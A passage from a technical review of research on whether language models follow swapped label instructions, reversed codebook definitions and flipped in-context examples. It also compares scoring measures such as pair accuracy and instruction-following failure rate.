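The split doesn't follow the type of task exactly. Both models kept their accuracy on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. On MRPC, which uses sentences from news sources for the same task, GPT-4 kept its accuracy, but ChatGPT's fell to 53 points below GPT-4's. A test with a single dataset could therefore have shown ChatGPT either following the swapped labels or keeping to the usual ones, depending on the dataset.

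### Does inference need more reasoning?

Li and colleagues suggest that swapped labels are harder for inference than for judging sentiment because inference takes more reasoning. To look into this, they let the models write a chain of thought by ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step."

With reasoning, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved a lot on inference and rose clearly above chance overall. On sentiment, reasoning made little difference, and it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on all three datasets. ChatGPT remained 16.8 points below its accuracy with natural class names and direct answers, and GPT-4 remained 24.3 points below. These gaps cover only the swapped class names, so they aren't directly comparable to the earlier gaps of 11.8 and 15.7 points, which average over all three unnatural verbalizers. The largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models stayed below chance even with reasoning.

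The improvement fits the explanation, but several other results do not. GPT-4 got at least 99% on SICK under the standard instruction without writing any reasoning, so it could do the inference in a single step. Combining inference with a mapping does not seem to have been too much for it either, because the neutral labels require the same combination, and GPT-4's average with them was nearly as high as with the natural labels. If it had done as badly on SICK with "foo" and "bar" as it did with swapped names, that dataset alone would have lowered the neutral average by 11 points.

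An overloaded model should also drift towards 50%, whereas GPT-4 was wrong on 99 or 100 of the 100 SICK items.

Including four solved examples in the prompt also had a large effect, almost closing the gap between natural and swapped names for a later version of GPT-4. The examples confirm that the swap is intended and show what an answer looks like, but they don't make the inference easier. ChatGPT gained little from them on most datasets, so this evidence applies only to GPT-4.

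A simpler explanation is that the familiar label is very hard to override on these datasets. Writing out steps would help in this case too, because the model can first name the relation between the sentences and then look up the rule for it. This explanation leaves open why "entailment" would be harder to override than "positive". The reason may be that "entailment" and "contradiction" are technical terms that appear in training data mostly as answers to this exact task, while "positive" and "negative" appear in many contexts.

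A tester could check this by keeping the SICK items and replacing the technical terms with plainer ones, such as "follows" and "conflicts", before swapping them. If accuracy recovered, the wording of the labels would be the cause. If it stayed near zero, the task itself would matter more than the wording.

### Stating a mapping or an operation

A label-swap instruction can state a mapping, as in Li and colleagues' prompts, or an operation, such as "return the opposite sentiment", which Farajidizaji and Raina used with the Qwen3.5 models. The right output is the same either way, but the model has to do slightly different things to produce it.

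With a mapping, the prompt already contains the required word, so the task doesn't depend on the meaning of "opposite". With an operation, the model must derive the output from its own classification. The operation also leaves the standard instruction intact at the start of the prompt ("Classify the sentiment of the following text"), so a model that follows only that part will give the original label instead of the swapped one. A fair comparison of the two wordings would use the same reviews and model, and add a neutral mapping as a control.

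Unlike a mapping, which is practical only for a short list of classes, an operation can apply to almost any answer. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Abilities of Language Models Using Knowledge Tasks*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) applied 13 instructions to questions from five datasets, most of them multiple-choice. Under some instructions, the model must give the correct answer in capitals, with its letters reversed, or increased by one if it is a number. Under others, it must sort the wrong options or build a string from the last letter of every option.

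Operations on numbers have a big advantage for scoring. Suppose the right option is 12, a wrong option is 15, and the model has to add one to the right answer.

| Output | Chose the right option | Added one |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | No |
| 16 | No | Yes |
| 15 | No | No |

Every combination gives a different output, provided that no other option is 13 or 16. But with two swapped labels, a model that judges wrongly and ignores the swap gives the correct output, as happened with the deadpan review. Murthy and colleagues used lists of likely wrong outputs to sort errors automatically into failures of knowledge, failures to follow the instruction, or both.

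Even asking for the text of the correct option instead of its label lowered performance by about 20% on average. The further instructions lowered it by another 10–40% in small and medium-sized models and by 5–40% in the largest ones, although all the models reasoned before answering. On a reduced version of the benchmark, GPT-4o gave exactly the right output for 47.9% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters for 39.5%. Two computer scientists who tried 75 of the prompts got 98.67% and 94.67% right.

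These drops in score arise partly because the tasks also test skills other than following instructions. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes it hard for them to reverse the spelling of a long sentence. The strict score also counts a missing comma as a failure. But some errors do look like misreadings of the instruction, such as adding 0.1 instead of 1.

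The best evidence comes from instructions that don't apply. A prompt might ask the model to add one to a numeric answer and leave any other answer alone. When the correct answer is a word, the model only has to print it, with no arithmetic or spelling involved. Performance still fell by 5–20%, even in the largest models. The longer prompt might explain part of the drop, and testing a harmless instruction of the same length would show how much.

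### Vision-language models

Developers often turn a language model into a vision-language model, which also accepts images, by attaching an image encoder and training the model further on questions about pictures. Shiono and colleagues tested whether this training damages the ability to follow instructions. They ran the 12 verbalizers on the same nine datasets but with many more items, for a total of 89,160 prompts. The prompts contained no images, so the results show how the training affected the models' handling of text.

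Training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common collection of image questions, lowered scores for all three groups of labels. The collection has no explicit instructions about output format, and scores improved when the researchers mixed in 5,000 examples with such instructions, about 3% of the total.

Shiono and colleagues scored each output by how much its words overlapped with those in the right answer (the F1 score), so low scores can come from wordiness as well as from ignoring the mapping. For example, when the right answer is "positive", the output "The movie review is positive" gets 0.4 instead of 1 because three of the four words that count are superfluous.

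A second measure, recall, checks only whether the words of the right answer appear somewhere in the output. After the researchers added the format examples, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8% in the model built on Llama 2, but only from 66.9% to 67.4% in the one built on Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 version seems to have learned mainly to leave out extra words, which made it better at following the format instruction but hardly any better at choosing the label.

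Overlap scoring has a worse problem with labels such as "entailment" and "not entailment". If the right output is "not entailment" and the model reverts to "entailment", every word it wrote is in the right answer and half of the right answer is in its output. The score is then

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

The opposite error gets the same score. Three of the nine datasets have labels like this when Li and colleagues' class names are used, so a model that completely ignored the swap would still get two thirds of the possible score on them. Exact match is a better metric for swapped labels, with invalid outputs counted separately.

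Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of extra words in an earlier study, *ChEF*. They asked nine vision-language models questions about images, using natural, neutral and unnatural answer labels. They let each model reason, then took the permitted label it gave the highest probability. They also concluded that the models struggled to follow instructions, which suggests that wordy answers are not the whole explanation.

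### Swapping the definitions

More recent experiments often swap the definitions in a codebook, the list of label definitions that social scientists write for sorting texts into categories. For example, the tester attaches the definition of a rally to the label "march" and asks the model to label a text. A model that follows the codebook should write the label whose definition fits the text.

This instruction is weaker than a stated mapping because it doesn't include an explicit statement that the labels have been swapped. A careful reader might suspect a mistake in the codebook, as they might with flipped examples.

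In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this on news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. The table shows what percentage of outputs matched the swapped definition and what percentage matched the original label.

| Texts | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: original | Llama 3.3 70B: definition | Llama 3.3 70B: original |
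|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Political violence | 12.9 | 20.9 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Party platforms | 3.2 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The Mistral figures are averages over ten rearrangements, with 1,000 texts each. The Llama figures come from a single rearrangement with 200 texts, so they are less certain.

Both models used the original labels more often than they followed the definitions. The protest codebook has eight labels, so a random choice would match the swapped definition 12.5% of the time, and Mistral did no better than that. Having more than two labels also lets the tester tell whether a model reverted to the original label or was confused. On political violence, about 65% of Mistral's outputs were valid labels that matched neither the definition nor the original, so confusion was a bigger problem than reversion.

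Further training on texts labelled by people made the models more accurate under the normal codebook, but it also strengthened the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues found that agreement with the original labels rose in all 60 comparisons, while agreement with the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. The tested models have at most 70 billion parameters and are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which may follow definitions much better.

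Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) included GPT-4 in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* and concluded, more favourably, that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. Their numbers may not support this. They used a correlation score that is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for random answers. On an inference task with three labels, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with correct definitions and averaged 0.74 across the five possible rearrangements.

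The meaning of GPT-4's 0.74 depends on which labels Mohammadi and colleagues counted as true. Their description of the score implies that they used the original labels. In that case, a model that judged every item correctly and always followed the rearranged definitions would average −0.2, and GPT-4's 0.74 would mean that it mostly ignored those definitions. If they instead changed the true labels to fit each rearrangement, 0.74 would mean that GPT-4 mostly followed the rearranged definitions.

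Another condition replaced the definitions with false ones. For instance, it defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. GPT-4 declined to answer on the inference task. A refusal is neither a reversion nor a correct reversed answer, and marking it as simply wrong would hide the fact that the model had detected the conflict.

Training can make models pay more attention to definitions. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) trained models to classify speech, such as customers' requests to a bank. In each training item, they replaced the label names with newly assigned meaningless symbols, so only the definitions showed which symbol was right. When definitions later contradicted the ordinary meaning of the labels, models trained this way kept 68% of their normal performance, compared with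 21% for models given standard instruction tuning.

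## Reversing the labels in the examples

A tester can also leave out the instruction. Suppose a prompt consists of a few dozen film reviews, each followed by a label, and the tester has swapped "positive" and "negative" throughout. "A dull script with no ideas" is labelled "positive", and "One of the year's best" is labelled "negative". The prompt ends with "A warm, funny film that earns its ending" and a blank for the label. If the model continues the pattern, it will output "negative".

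In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model. Flipped examples test whether this learning can overcome the model's prior. They are a poor test of obedience, because the prompt contains no instructions and the flipped labels could be mistakes.

Researchers disagree on which output is better. Wei and colleagues, who ran the best-known version of the test in 2023, present flipping as an ability. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeats the test with 1,000 items per dataset and also finds that larger models change their answers more, but describes them as more easily affected by noise. Both descriptions fit the same outputs. If the prompt had told the models to swap the labels, researchers would have regarded flipping as following the instruction rather than as sensitivity to noise.

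### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues used seven tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and detecting hate speech. They excluded one task, sorting questions into six types, from the flipping test because it has more than two classes. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, or 32 in total, and they tested 100 items per dataset. They flipped a rising share of the example labels, from none to all. At 50% the labels are random, and above that most contradict their usual meaning.

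The test items kept their original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score 0%. A low score therefore means success. With two labels, subtracting the score from 100% gives the accuracy on the flipped labels, as long as every output is one of the two labels.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct examples and 22.5% with fully flipped ones, a reversed accuracy of 77.5%. Reversing every answer would have given it 9.7%, so its score fell about 84% of the way to a full reversal. Google's PaLM, a base model, got as low as 31%, or 69% reversed accuracy. The GPT-3 models fell no further than about chance. A model that ignored the examples would have kept its original score, so the flipped examples weakened GPT-3's prior without overcoming it.

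Wei and colleagues concluded that models' ability to override what they learned in pretraining emerges with size. But they count even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, as a "small" model because it behaves like the smaller ones. This makes their conclusion partly circular, and something other than size must separate GPT-3 from the models that followed the reversed labels.

Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following flipped labels, and the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did better than random guessing. Tuning did not make it worse at learning from examples in general, since the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6% when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning made the model better at learning new mappings but increased its reliance on prior knowledge even more.

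The finding may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI had also tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it flipped its predictions more than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether the two shared a base model. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability PaLM had lost.

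### Right answers with little confidence

A model can output the flipped label with low confidence. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested open models from the Llama and Falcon families on nine tasks. They started with no examples in the prompt and added them until it was full. They also recorded the probability of each label, which accuracy doesn't capture, since a correct label counts the same at 51% as at 99%.

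With flipped examples, accuracy rose clearly above chance, even in models much smaller than PaLM. Kossen and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models stayed much less certain than with ordinary labels. Their certainty levelled off well before the prompt was full, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap. With the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", the models learned both assignments equally well, more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the flipped ones, so the difficulty with flipped labels comes from the meaning of the words.

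### How the two pulls change with size

Larger models flip more, even though their presumably stronger priors might be expected to make them flip less. Gao and Gao (2026) investigated why in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave prompts with twelve examples and no instruction to base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each prompt had one version with the usual labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, and another with the labels swapped.

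Their measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other label. The unit is the nat, and a margin of 2 nats means that the model considers the first label about seven times as likely. With ordinary labels, the examples and the meaning of the words pull the same way. With flipped labels they pull in opposite directions. Writing *E* for the pull of the examples and *W* for the pull of the words,

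ordinary margin = *E* + *W* and flipped margin = *E* − *W*.

*E* is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and *W* is half their difference. This assumes that the examples influence the model equally strongly in both versions, which may be only roughly true.

| Model size (parameters) | Pull of the examples (nats) | Pull of the words (nats) | Flipped margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
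| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model. In the largest, the pull of the examples is stronger by 1.05 nats, which makes the flipped label only about three times as likely as the usual one. When the labels have their usual meaning, the right label is more than 800 times as likely as the wrong one in the same model. The small margin with flipped labels agrees with the low certainty that Kossen and colleagues found.

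Gao and Gao also removed the models' attention heads one at a time. Attention heads carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Some heads weaken the pull of the words, so removing them strengthens it. Their combined effect grew from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, rising along with the flipped margin. Four models from one family are too few to show that these heads cause the trend.

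Instruction tuning made both pulls about two and a half times as strong in the 4-billion-parameter model, raising that of the examples to 7.30 nats and that of the words to 6.75. The difference between them, the flipped margin, rose slightly from 0.35 to 0.55. Instruction tuning strengthened the prior in this model, as it did in PaLM, but without the loss of flipping that Wei and colleagues saw.

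### A score that can only be zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) reached the much stronger conclusion that examples alone cannot make models of 1 to 12 billion parameters flip their labels. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt. The main measure, the semantic override rate, was exactly zero across thousands of predictions.

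The formula for this rate counts the outputs that match both the true label and the flipped label. No output can match both, since the true label for a positive review is "positive" and the flipped one is "negative". Every model therefore scores zero, whether it follows the flipped examples, ignores them or guesses, so the score is no evidence about the models.

Krishna Kumar describes the rate differently in words, as counting predictions that are correct under the flipped mapping. That is the reversed accuracy, which was far from zero. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with eight examples.

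| Dataset | Number of labels | Correct examples: true label | Flipped examples: flipped label | Flipped examples: true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 92.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 93.7% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 2 | 64.6% | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 2 | 66.8% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 78.4% | 28.4% | 71.6% |
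| MNLI (inference) | 3 | 77.6% | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| SNLI (inference) | 3 | 74.8% | 23.8% | 53.9% |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 85.6% | 20.8% | 43.9% |

If the model had ignored the flipped examples on SST-2, its reversed accuracy would have been 7.5%, by the mirror identity. It was 52.6%, so the eight examples moved the model about halfway to a complete flip. On QQP, they had very little effect. On the datasets with three or four labels, the model gave the true label about twice as often as the flipped one, and on AG News about 35% of its answers matched neither.

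Eight examples may be too few. On film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5–10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, with no sign of levelling off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 examples, mostly on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that learning flipped sentiment labels took substantially more examples than learning the other behaviours studied. The task also matters. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that, on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, examples alone worked very badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, while further training worked much better.

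Krishna Kumar's prompts also differ from those of Wei and colleagues in that each one opened with an ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG. The flipped examples contradicted that instruction, so a model that gave the true label was following it. This may partly explain the 47.4% on SST-2.

### Copying labels without learning the rule

A model can also get a reversed accuracy of about 50% by copying labels from the prompt without connecting them to the texts. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples had a balanced mix of correct labels.

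Liu then replaced the labels with a mix of five nonsense words. Four models gave these words a combined probability of 42–67% and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. The models seem to have treated the words in the label position as a list of permitted answers. Wrong labels reduced accuracy much less when they varied. When Liu assigned the labels of four animals at random, three models still got 45–73% right, but when all the examples shared one label, they got none right.

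A single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came just before the test item, but had no effect at the start of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found a milder effect of order, in which models shown equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples leaned towards whichever labelling came last.

A model that just repeats the last label would get about half the items right in a flipped-label test with two balanced classes, without having learned the reversal. To detect this, the tester can run every item twice, once with a "positive" example last and once with a "negative" one. If the answer changes with the last label, the model is copying. Neither Krishna Kumar's averages nor the GPT-3 scores at chance level can rule out such copying.

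The prompt format matters too. Two instruction-tuned models also copied heavily, with gaps of 52–87 points, when given the examples as plain text. When Liu used the chat format from the models' training, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama 3.2 3B, and the pattern reversed in Qwen2.5 7B. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but testers should at least use the format in which people normally use the model.

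### Instruction against examples

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, test whether a model follows an instruction when the examples contradict it. In one of their conversations, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", but the researchers fill in the model's next 1 to 50 answers as "EU". The user then asks one more question, which the model answers itself. Neither "USA" nor "EU" is a natural answer to a question about chemistry, so the prior hardly matters, and the output shows whether the instruction or the pattern is stronger.

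Five of the 16 instructions required a fixed answer, and eight required a task, such as translating each question into Russian when all the earlier answers were in French. The other three were follow-ups tested on only three models. The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed answers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
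| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

The paper's headline compliance range of 1% to 99% covers only the fixed answers. For tasks, the range was 4% to 70%. Four of the models followed the fixed-answer instruction no more than half the time after a single contrary answer. Compliance with these instructions did not correlate significantly with scores on a hard science test or on an ordinary instruction-following test. So a model can do well on standard benchmarks and still fail to follow a very simple instruction when its earlier answers contradict it.

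Reasoning helped a lot in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on tasks, and Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed answers. But in one case, Hermes 4's reasoning identified the earlier answers as mistakes and settled on "USA", and the model then wrote "EU".

The prior affected the results again when the fixed answers had a meaning. The models followed the instruction to write "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, but "I hate being helpful" only 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, following 87% of the instructions that agreed with its values or with the facts and 6% of those that didn't. A tester who used only the first kind would have considered it very resistant to examples.

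The length and variety of the answers also affected the results. In one follow-up, the models had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" after a series of answers that were all "economics". Three models averaged 43%, close to their 39% for "USA". They averaged 69% when told to write a few sentences about a random animal, and 57% for a random geography topic. Understanding the question seems to matter less than producing varied text. Flipped-label tests nearly always use one-word answers, so they probably overstate how strongly examples would affect a model in ordinary conversation.

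These conversations differ from flipped examples in that the contrary answers appear to be the model's own, while a user who supplies flipped examples seems to be showing what the answers should look like. But the user here also never objects to the wrong answers. Hermes 4 once reasoned from this sort of evidence that the user must have meant French and had written "Russian" by mistake, which is a defensible reading of an odd conversation.

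Camassa and Shiller therefore tried telling six models that the earlier answers were not their own. Five then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attributed this drop to noise from a smaller sample. With 15 conversations at each length, however, a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The added explanation also named the competing answer, which may have made "EU" more prominent.

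### When telling and showing disagree

The table uses a positive review to show what each kind of prompt can reveal. It lists the output that each influence would produce if it alone determined the answer.

| Prompt | Instruction | Examples | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap instruction, no examples | negative | – | positive |
| Flipped examples, no instruction | – | negative | positive |
| Standard instruction, flipped examples | positive | negative | positive |
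| Swap instruction, ordinary examples | negative | positive | positive |
| Instruction says "foo", examples show "bar" | foo | bar | positive |

Krishna Kumar's prompts match the third row, where a model gives the same output whether it follows the instruction or its prior. In the fourth row, the examples and the prior lead to the same output. Only the last row gives a different output for each influence, because the usual meanings of "foo" and "bar" favour neither the instruction nor the examples.

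A model may pass the first test and fail the second. Li and colleagues drew this contrast for large instruction-tuned models. An instruction makes clear that the reversed labels are intentional, and the model doesn't have to discover the rule.

A base model is more likely to show the opposite result, passing with flipped examples but failing with an instruction. For such a model, 32 flipped labels in a row are a strong pattern, while a single sentence asking for a swap may have little effect. It can look flexible in the 2023 test and still be of little use to someone who gives it instructions without examples.

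The two methods can also be combined, but the instruction's effect then depends on the number of examples. Kossen and colleagues placed an instruction before the flipped examples, such as a statement that negative means positive and positive means negative. At best, this helped when there were few examples. It made no difference when there were many, and accuracy sometimes dipped in between, as if the instruction had lost its influence. A test with many examples therefore mostly measures how the model responds to the examples, even if the prompt begins with a clear instruction.

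Llama 3.3 70B did well on one test and poorly on another. Told to give a fixed answer, it did so 99% of the time despite contrary examples, the best result of the 13 models. But when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions in a codebook, it gave the original label about twice as often, or more, as the label whose definition fitted. These results show that the model can follow an explicit instruction when the examples contradict it, but falls back on a label's usual meaning when the prompt changes that meaning without announcing the change.

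## Scoring the answers

Testing an item under both a standard and a reversed instruction produces two answers, and researchers score these pairs in at least five ways. The scores measure different things, so with the same answers, a model can appear to follow instructions by one score but not by another.

### Five measures

Reversed accuracy is the share of all items that the model answers as the reversed instruction requires. It doesn't show why the model fails on the other items. The model may have ignored the reversal, or it may be unable to do the task.

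Pair accuracy is stricter, because an item counts only if both answers are right:

pair accuracy = (items right under both instructions) / (all items).

The score measures how often a model both does the task and adapts when the instruction changes. A model that always repeats its answer after the change scores zero.

The Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), which Farajidizaji and Raina introduced, leaves out the items that the model got wrong to begin with:

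IFFR = (items right under the standard instruction that get the same answer under the reversed one) / (items right under the standard instruction).

It shows how often a model reverts on items that it can evidently do, so a lower rate is better. The answer change rate, which Yoon and colleagues used for negated questions, starts from the same items but counts the opposite outcome:

answer change rate = (items right at first whose answer changes under negation) / (items right at first).

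If each question has only one true answer, the two rates add up to 100%.

These four measures use only the model's final choice. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also measured whether negation moves the model's preference in the right direction at all. Suppose a model reads "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and considers "frog" 50 times as likely as "dog". With "not" in place of "indeed", it considers "frog" only three times as likely. The model still chooses "frog", which is wrong, but its preference has moved towards "dog". Sensitivity is the share of items with such a move:

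sensitivity = (items for which *p*(reversed answer) / *p*(usual answer) is higher under negation) / (all items).

The table gives the scores of the obeying, habitual and guessing models from the film-review example. The last column covers four-option questions on which any wrong option counts as correct under the reversed instruction.

| Measure | Obeying | Habitual | Guessing, two labels | Guessing, four options |
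|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed accuracy | 90% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Pair accuracy | 90% | 0% | 25% | 19% |
| IFFR | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Answer change rate | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

The obeying model's sensitivity is 90% because it misreads the deadpan review, so its preference on that review moves the wrong way. The habitual model's sensitivity is about 50% if the reversal only shifts its probabilities at random. Calculating these values before a test also exposes faulty formulas. For example, Krishna Kumar's override rate would be zero in every column.

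Sensitivity counts a tiny shift as much as a large one. Zhou and colleagues found values above 95% in models that got only about half of the negated prompts right, so a high value does not mean that a model will follow the negation. To check whether "not" might shift the probabilities of any two words this much, they replaced the two answers with random words 500 times for each model. The average shift was always smaller. But "indeed" may itself make "frog" more likely, in which case part of the shift comes from removing "indeed". A third prompt with neither "indeed" nor "not" would separate the two effects.

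### Why two accuracies are not enough

Pair accuracy can't be calculated from the standard and reversed accuracies, because they don't show whether the model got the same items right both times. In *IBBench-Light* (2026), models had to carry out a directive in one prompt of each pair and only process it as text in the other. A Mistral model got 102 of 144 prompts right in the first form and 92 in the second. With those totals, it could have got both prompts right in anywhere from 50 to 92 pairs, and it actually did so in 60.

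Results from the same benchmark show that avoiding the habitual answer is not enough. When the task was only to process the directive, a Qwen model and a Phi model each responded as if told to carry it out in 15 of 144 cases. They did equally well on that measure, but Qwen completed 97 pairs and Phi completed two.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) used pairs of conversations with different right answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 43.4% of single items, but it got both items right in only 2.7% of pairs. If its two answers had been independent, it would have got both right in about 19% of pairs, so it must often have given the same answer to both.

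### Two worked examples

Farajidizaji and Raina score responses to the reversed prompts against the original answer, so the score is how often a model still gives that answer. On Multi-class Sentiment, a set of 3,276 short informal texts, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a standard accuracy of 90.24%. When told to return the opposite sentiment, it still gave the true label for 9.99% of the texts. The IFFR was only 2.74%, which suggests that the 9.99% figure overstates how often the model disobeyed the instruction.

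Multiplying the IFFR by the standard accuracy shows that reversions make up 2.5% of all texts. The other 7.5 points must come from the 9.8% of texts that the model first mislabelled. It reversed its own wrong label on about three quarters of those, which produced the true label.

| Under the standard instruction | True label under reversal | Opposite label under reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
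| Right | 2.5% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Wrong | 7.5% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| Total | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

So only a quarter of the apparent failures to follow the instruction were reversions on texts that the model had classified correctly. The table also gives the pair accuracy, 87.8%, which with two labels always equals the standard accuracy multiplied by (1 − IFFR).

The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, shows the opposite problem. On MAWPS, a set of 355 arithmetic word problems, it had to return twice the right answer. It gave the original answer to only 27.33% of the problems, whereas on sentiment it gave the true label to 83–95% of the texts. The lower figure mainly reflects weak arithmetic, not better instruction following. The model could solve only 27.04% of the problems under the standard instruction, and it reverted to the original answer on most of those, with an IFFR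 of 60.83%.

Here, the reversions make up about 16.4% of all problems. The other 10.9 points come from problems the model got wrong under the standard instruction but solved when asked to double the answer. One of the reversed prompts tells the model to "first find the correct answer internally", which may have helped.

These figures are all means over three wordings, so multiplying them gives only an approximate result. The possible error is the product of the two standard deviations, which is at most about half a point for MAWPS and practically zero for the sentiment example.

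### What IFFR leaves out

If the right answer to a sum is 12 and the model has to double it, IFFR counts only the output 12 as a failure. It treats 22 and 500 the same as 24, the correct output. The 0.8-billion-parameter model gave a number other than the original answer on 39% of the MAWPS problems it could solve, but some or all of those numbers may be wrong, so its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 10.6%.

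The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models have almost the same IFFR on MAWPS (24.2% and 25.2%), even though the smaller one solves 40% of the problems and the larger one solves 71%. The larger model may double its answers correctly far more often, but IFFR would not reflect this.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because every wrong option is acceptable, but they make guessing harder to rule out. The 9-billion-parameter model had an IFFR of 25.09% on RACE-Middle, a reading test with four options. It could have got this score by following the instruction on about three quarters of the questions and giving the correct answer on the rest, or by choosing at random whenever the prompt contained the word "incorrect".

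Reporting every outcome on the conditional items removes much of the ambiguity. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this when testing models with misleading passages. It keeps the items that a model answers correctly with a control passage, then replaces that passage with a misleading one. When the misleading passage came first, the models on average stayed correct on 59.7% of these items, gave the answer the passage was meant to induce on 37.3%, declined to answer on 2.7%, and chose another wrong answer on 0.3%. For a doubling task, the categories would be the doubled answer, the original answer, any other number, and no answer.

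Conditional scores also compare models on different items. If a model solves only easy problems, its IFFR covers only those, while a stronger model's IFFR also covers harder ones. A tester can check how much this matters by recalculating the IFFR on only the items that every model solved.

### Right answers without the rule

A model may give an answer that matches the reversed instruction without having followed it, as happened with the deadpan review. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) found many such answers in *Not What You Meant*, where they gave six models sets of logical rules and told them how to interpret "not".

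In one kind of rule set, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. If *b* is true, *c* must be false, which makes *d* true and therefore *b* false. Assuming *b* is false also leads to a contradiction, so the rules have no consistent solution. Another rule makes *a* true if *b* is true, and the model has to say whether *a* is true.

The loop in the rules leaves no consistent solution, so the right answer depends on the instruction. Under a "credulous" reading, a statement holds if it is true in at least one consistent solution, so the answer is no. Under a "skeptical" reading, a statement holds if it is true in every consistent solution, so the answer is yes, because there is no solution in which it is false. A model that works through the rules without noticing the loop will tend to answer yes, and so gets the skeptical question right by accident.

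Bao and colleagues call an answer "earned" if the model's written reasoning states that no consistent solution exists. The table shows the results on 30 rule sets.

| Model | Skeptical: right | Credulous: right | Skeptical: earned | Credulous: earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 23 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 14 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 30 | 29 | 30 |
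| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

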